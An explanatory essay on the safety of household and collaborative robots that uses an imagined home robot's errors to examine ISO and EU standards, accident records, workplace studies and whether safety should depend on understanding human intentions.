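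A robot can also act on a wrong guess about what someone wants. For example, Ana might reach past the gripper for a glass while the robot is holding the carving knife. If the robot interprets her movement as an offer to carry the knife, it might hold the knife out and let go. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the robot arm that tracked people's hands often made similar mistakes.

Plans also change during a task. Ana and the robot are carrying the table back to the wall when a child runs behind her. She stops, but the robot keeps pushing and the table hits her. Her brother would feel the resistance and look up. A robot with a force sensor would detect the resistance too, but it would have to work out that she had stopped rather than that the table had caught on the carpet.

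Finally, Ana may expect help that the robot doesn't give. She backs away from the table with a stack of plates, towards the open dishwasher door. Her brother would shout, but nobody designed the robot to watch where she is going. She might have looked behind her if she had been alone. Here the robot contributes to an accident without moving, because she relied on it as she would on a human partner.

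### Limits on speed, distance and force

The most developed rules are for factories. ISO (2025) published the current edition of ISO 10218-2, on industrial robot applications, in February 2025. It excludes service robots and household products, so it doesn't cover Ana's robot, but it shows what engineers mean by collaboration. The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" and refers instead to collaborative tasks. As quoted by IDEC, an automation company, it defines these by whether "both the robot application and operator(s) are within the same safeguarded space". A person and a robot can meet this definition while working towards different outcomes.

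One way to protect people in a shared space is to make the robot slow down or stop before anyone can reach it. Suppose Ana walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, a speed that safety engineers commonly assume. Its arm is moving towards her at 0.5 metres a second, and it needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 to stop. During that time:

- Ana covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres;
- the arm covers 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 metres before it starts to brake;
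- the arm covers about 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.075 metres while braking evenly.

The robot therefore has to start reacting when she is at least 77 centimetres away, plus a margin for sensor error. The calculation doesn't use her reason for walking towards the robot, so the method works equally well for people who share no goal with it.

If a robot has to touch people, designers limit its force and pressure. Both matter because the same force produces more pressure on a smaller area. A push of 50 newtons produces 5 newtons per square centimetre through a flat surface of 10 square centimetres, but 500 through a fork tip of 0.1 square centimetres. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists a new test of the maximum force that certain industrial robots can exert.

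ISO 13482 (ISO, 2014), the standard for personal care robots, covers robots like Ana's. It defines a protective stop as an interruption that lets a robot come to rest in an orderly way. It also defines limits on the speed and force of any point on the robot, above which the risk becomes unacceptable. When ISO published the standard, there were no complete and internationally recognised data on how hard a collision has to be to cause pain or injury. Manufacturers must estimate the risks of each design and show that any remaining risk is acceptable.

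In its guidance on the standard, ISO (2019) notes that, besides stopping, a robot can adjust its speed to the distance and relative speed of obstacles. The guidance compares a mobile servant robot's role to a butler's or waiter's. Such robots sometimes have to touch people, for example when handing something over. Manufacturers should keep intended contact free of pain and discomfort, and avoid unintended contact. They can decide in advance which kinds of contact they intend, but the robot still needs some signal that a particular handover has begun. If it misreads the signal, the force limit should keep the contact gentle, but the robot could still injure someone by letting go of a knife.

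ISO is replacing the 2014 edition of ISO 13482. In June 2026, it still listed the new edition as a final draft awaiting approval, although *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar page from the certification company Intertek, already refers to a 2026 edition. An earlier draft (ISO, 2024) extends the standard to service robots in homes and workplaces generally, and adds requirements on cybersecurity and on using lifts. The draft deals primarily with human safety, whereas the 2014 edition also includes pets and property where appropriate.

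### Humanoids and the limits of a stop button

A protective stop usually makes a wheeled robot safer, but a robot on two legs may fall over if it loses power. ISO is drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay upright. The draft has reached the committee stage, where a technical committee reviews it. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, work began in July 2025 and is scheduled to take three years. Novanta supplies robot parts and takes part in the working group.

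Even then, the standard will cover only industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for robots used elsewhere. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation from the standards body ASTM, criticizes existing standards for overlooking unstable bodies, emotional influence and untrained users. A humanoid at Ana's table would raise all three problems. If she pressed the stop button because it was about to take the wrong plate, it might fall on the child beside her.

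RobotToday's *Standards and Regulations* claims that only China has a complete national standard for humanoids. It says the Chinese standard certifies the robot's intelligence, whereas North American rules certify how and where people use the robot. RobotToday is a trade site, so this is weaker evidence than the standard itself. A robot could also do well on an intelligence test without being able to tell what the person in front of it intends.

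### What the rules require of a robot's decisions

ISO 13482 requires manufacturers to give particular attention to the uncertainty of a robot's autonomous decisions and to the hazards of wrong ones. A manufacturer might therefore consider a case such as tablets in a saucer. The standard also lists "normal but unexpected movement" of the robot as something to consider, which could include a gripper reaching for a plate that Ana assumed it would leave.

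These duties fall on the manufacturer, who could meet them by preventing the robot from handling saucers, even if the robot has no representation of the reason. ISO's 2019 guidance assumes that the manufacturer bears full responsibility for what the robot does autonomously, and that a person who uses it as intended bears none for harm from its decisions. It justifies this on the grounds that robots at the time made only simple decisions. ISO expected a later edition to say more as robots became more autonomous, and the 2024 draft keeps a clause on autonomous decisions and actions.

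Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that the revision covers hazards and risk assessment but lacks limits, tests and enforcement suited to the complexities of people and robots working together. The 2024 draft does include a section on verification for autonomous decisions, and an earlier companion document from ISO (2020) lists a test of their reliability. But a robot could pass such a test by reliably making the decision its designers wanted, and still wash the tablets.

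European law deals more directly with learned behaviour. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, the EU Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of higher-risk products that an independent body must assess. One category covers safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour can change by itself. If Ana's robot learned which dishes to clear but used a conventional program to avoid hitting people, the learned part, which would cause the mistake with the tablets, would apparently not fall into this category.

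In its ergonomics provisions, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (EUR-Lex, 2023) comes closest to requiring machines to understand people. Machinery with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must, where relevant, respond adequately to people, including to their words, gestures and body movements. It must also tell operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why. A robot that announced "I'm taking this saucer because it's on the table" would give Ana's father a chance to object. The regulation also requires manufacturers to keep such machinery within its defined task and movement space, but that wouldn't help him, since clearing saucers is part of the task.

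A robot can stop whenever someone raises a hand without representing why she raised it, so responding to a gesture doesn't require understanding the intention behind it. The regulation also excludes household appliances covered by certain other EU product laws, so whether it applies to a particular home robot may depend on how regulators classify the robot.

Manufacturers had also expected to comply with the EU's AI Act, but a 2026 amendment moved machinery to a different part of that Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this exempts machinery from the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI. In *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, Intertek expects the EU to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead. The legal requirements for robots that learn are therefore not yet fully settled.

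None of these rules makes basic protection depend on whether a robot understands a person's intention. The table shows how far they apply in the four cases at Ana's house.

| What happens | Limits on movement and force | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| The robot washes the tablets | No help, since it hits nobody | The manufacturer must consider wrong decisions |
| It lets go of the knife | They soften contact with the robot, but a falling knife can still cut | The manufacturer can restrict which objects it hands over |
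| It pushes the table after Ana stops | They can reduce the force on her | A stop function, if she can reach it or the robot detects the problem |
| It doesn't warn her about the door | No help, since it isn't moving | Instructions can tell her what the robot won't notice |

### What accident records count

Robots have killed few people at work compared with other machinery, but the records contain little information about robots' goals. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Larry Layne found 41 deaths in a national census of fatal injuries at work. The robot was stationary in 83% of these deaths, and in 78% a robot operating under its own power struck the person. Many of these people were doing maintenance.

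Nonfatal accidents follow a similar pattern. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 robot-related accidents between 2015 and 2022 in the severe injury reports that American employers file with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mostly fractures of the legs and feet.

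A robot that strikes a technician inside its enclosure is usually doing its normal job at the wrong moment. The cause may be a skipped safety procedure or a sensor that failed to detect the technician. A different goal wouldn't obviously have prevented the accident. This suggests mistaken goals played a small part in these accidents, but the records can't confirm it. The scheme for coding workplace injuries covers the event, the injury, the part of the body and the object involved. It has no code for a machine with the wrong goal, so there is no recorded rate of mistaken goals to compare with mechanical faults.

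Even a detailed report may leave the cause of an accident open to interpretation. In July 2022, *The Guardian* reported that a chess-playing robot at a tournament in Moscow had gripped and broken a seven-year-old boy's finger after he moved before it had finished its own move. A Russian chess official said that the boy had broken the safety rules by not waiting. An investigator could call this a procedural fault, because the boy moved early, or a sensing fault, because the robot didn't distinguish a finger from a chess piece. One could also say that the robot continued with its plan after its partner had changed the situation. A human opponent would have let go without needing to know the boy's strategy.

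Accident records also leave out most of what could go wrong when a robot helps someone at home. OSHA's severe injury reports cover amputations, the loss of an eye and hospital admissions among employees, so they don't include a missed dose at home, a near miss or a cut that needs only a plaster. The counts can't be turned into an accident rate without figures for how many hours people spend near robots. Robots that handle household objects are only now reaching homes, so a lack of recorded accidents is weak evidence that they are safe.

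To identify a mistaken goal, an investigator would need to know what the robot was aiming at and what it had inferred about the people around it. A classical planner could record both, but a learned policy might leave only camera images and a record of movements. The Machinery Regulation requires certain software-based safety systems to record data about their safety-related decisions. That data could help explain why a robot failed to stop, but perhaps not why it picked up the saucer.

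### Robots in warehouses, hospitals and homes

Accident reports are written after somebody gets hurt, but workplace studies can also show how robots change the work. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Robots were associated with about 40% fewer severe injuries but about 77% more of the less severe ones. Robots can spare workers some walking and heavy handling, but people who stay in one place and pick items faster may repeat the same movements more often.

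The extra injuries could have happened even if every robot understood people correctly. A robot that brings shelves to a worker may do what the employer wants, while the worker would prefer a slower pace. Better goal inference wouldn't settle whose preference the robot should serve, and it might even help the employer raise the pace.

In *Robots in Organizations* (2008), Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi observed that the same autonomous delivery robot suited some hospital staff and disrupted the work of others. Staff on the postpartum wards fitted it into their routine. Those on the medical wards had little tolerance for interruptions and resisted the robot, and clutter and traffic blocked its path. Its task was the same in both places. A nurse with a very sick patient might want the delivery but not want to deal with the robot just then, and a goal condition satisfied by the delivery's arrival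 wouldn't capture that.

People also make up for what robots don't understand. Sung and colleagues found in *"My Roomba Is Rambo"* (2007) that owners of a robot vacuum cleaner worked to fit it into their homes. If Ana learned to move her father's tablets before starting the robot, she would prevent an accident, which would therefore not appear in any record. She would also be doing the part of the job that required knowing what the tablets were for. Her guests wouldn't know to move them, so the arrangement would be least reliable on evenings when she had guests and most needed help.

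### Whether safety should depend on understanding

One view is that safety should never depend on a robot sharing anyone's goal. A robot's estimate of what Ana wants is most likely to be wrong when she does something unusual, such as stumbling. An engineer can test whether an arm stops within 10 centimetres, but can't test for every reason a person might reach across a table. The robot also has to be safe around people who aren't working with it, such as a visiting toddler who wants to climb into the dishwasher.

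There is a strong argument for keeping a robot's limits on speed and force independent of goal inference. If the robot becomes confident that Ana is about to take a bowl, it can hold the bowl out, but it shouldn't switch off the limit that protects her if the guess is wrong. The same applies to assistance games, in which the robot tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows. Uncertainty about her reward gives the robot a reason to be careful, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will notice her hand.

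The opposing view is that a home robot can't be safe unless it has some understanding of what people want, because many household dangers don't come from collisions. Limits on movement wouldn't protect the tablets, and stopping can cause harm if the robot is holding a pan of boiling water or helping someone out of a chair. Designers could write a rule for each case, but more unusual situations arise in homes than anyone will list. A robot that knew the tablets were there for Ana's father to take would need fewer rules.

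Some of the required understanding concerns danger rather than goals. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to help robots identify hazards, assess and reduce the risks, and report them to people. A person and ChatGPT build a model of a setting, such as a house with curious children and pets. A simple chatbot then challenges the model by listing what could happen and questioning the assumptions behind each action. The team revises the model and repeats the process. In 200 planning tasks for a team of robots on Mars, the benefit levelled off after about six rounds.

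Sheetz and colleagues also report that robots with different bodies learned to assess risks in a household and a lunar habitat. This is evidence that robots can reason about hazards that designers left out of the first model, but not that they would injure fewer people in real homes. The work also shows that robots can help with some safety problems without sharing a person's goal. A robot could warn Ana about the dishwasher door because it detected a person walking backwards towards an obstacle, whatever she was trying to do with the plates.

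The tablets are different, because whether moving them is harmful depends on what somebody means to do with them. If Ana's father had already taken his dose and left the rest for her to throw away, clearing the saucer would be helpful. The robot could handle this safely without sharing an intention with him in Bratman's or Gilbert's sense, by leaving unfamiliar objects alone or by asking. But a robot that left everything doubtful alone would be of little use, and one that asked about every saucer would be tiresome, so a robot that is better at judging what people want can safely do more.

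The two views are hardest to reconcile when a robot has to be strong. If a weak arm wrongly predicts that Ana is handing it a bowl, it can touch her without harming her. A robot that helps her father stand up needs enough force to lift him, which is also enough to hurt him. It can still move slowly, spread its force over a wide area of his body and stop if he resists. But if he is only leaning forward to reach his glass, the force that would help him stand could throw him off balance, and designers can't reduce it much further without making the robot too weak to help him stand.
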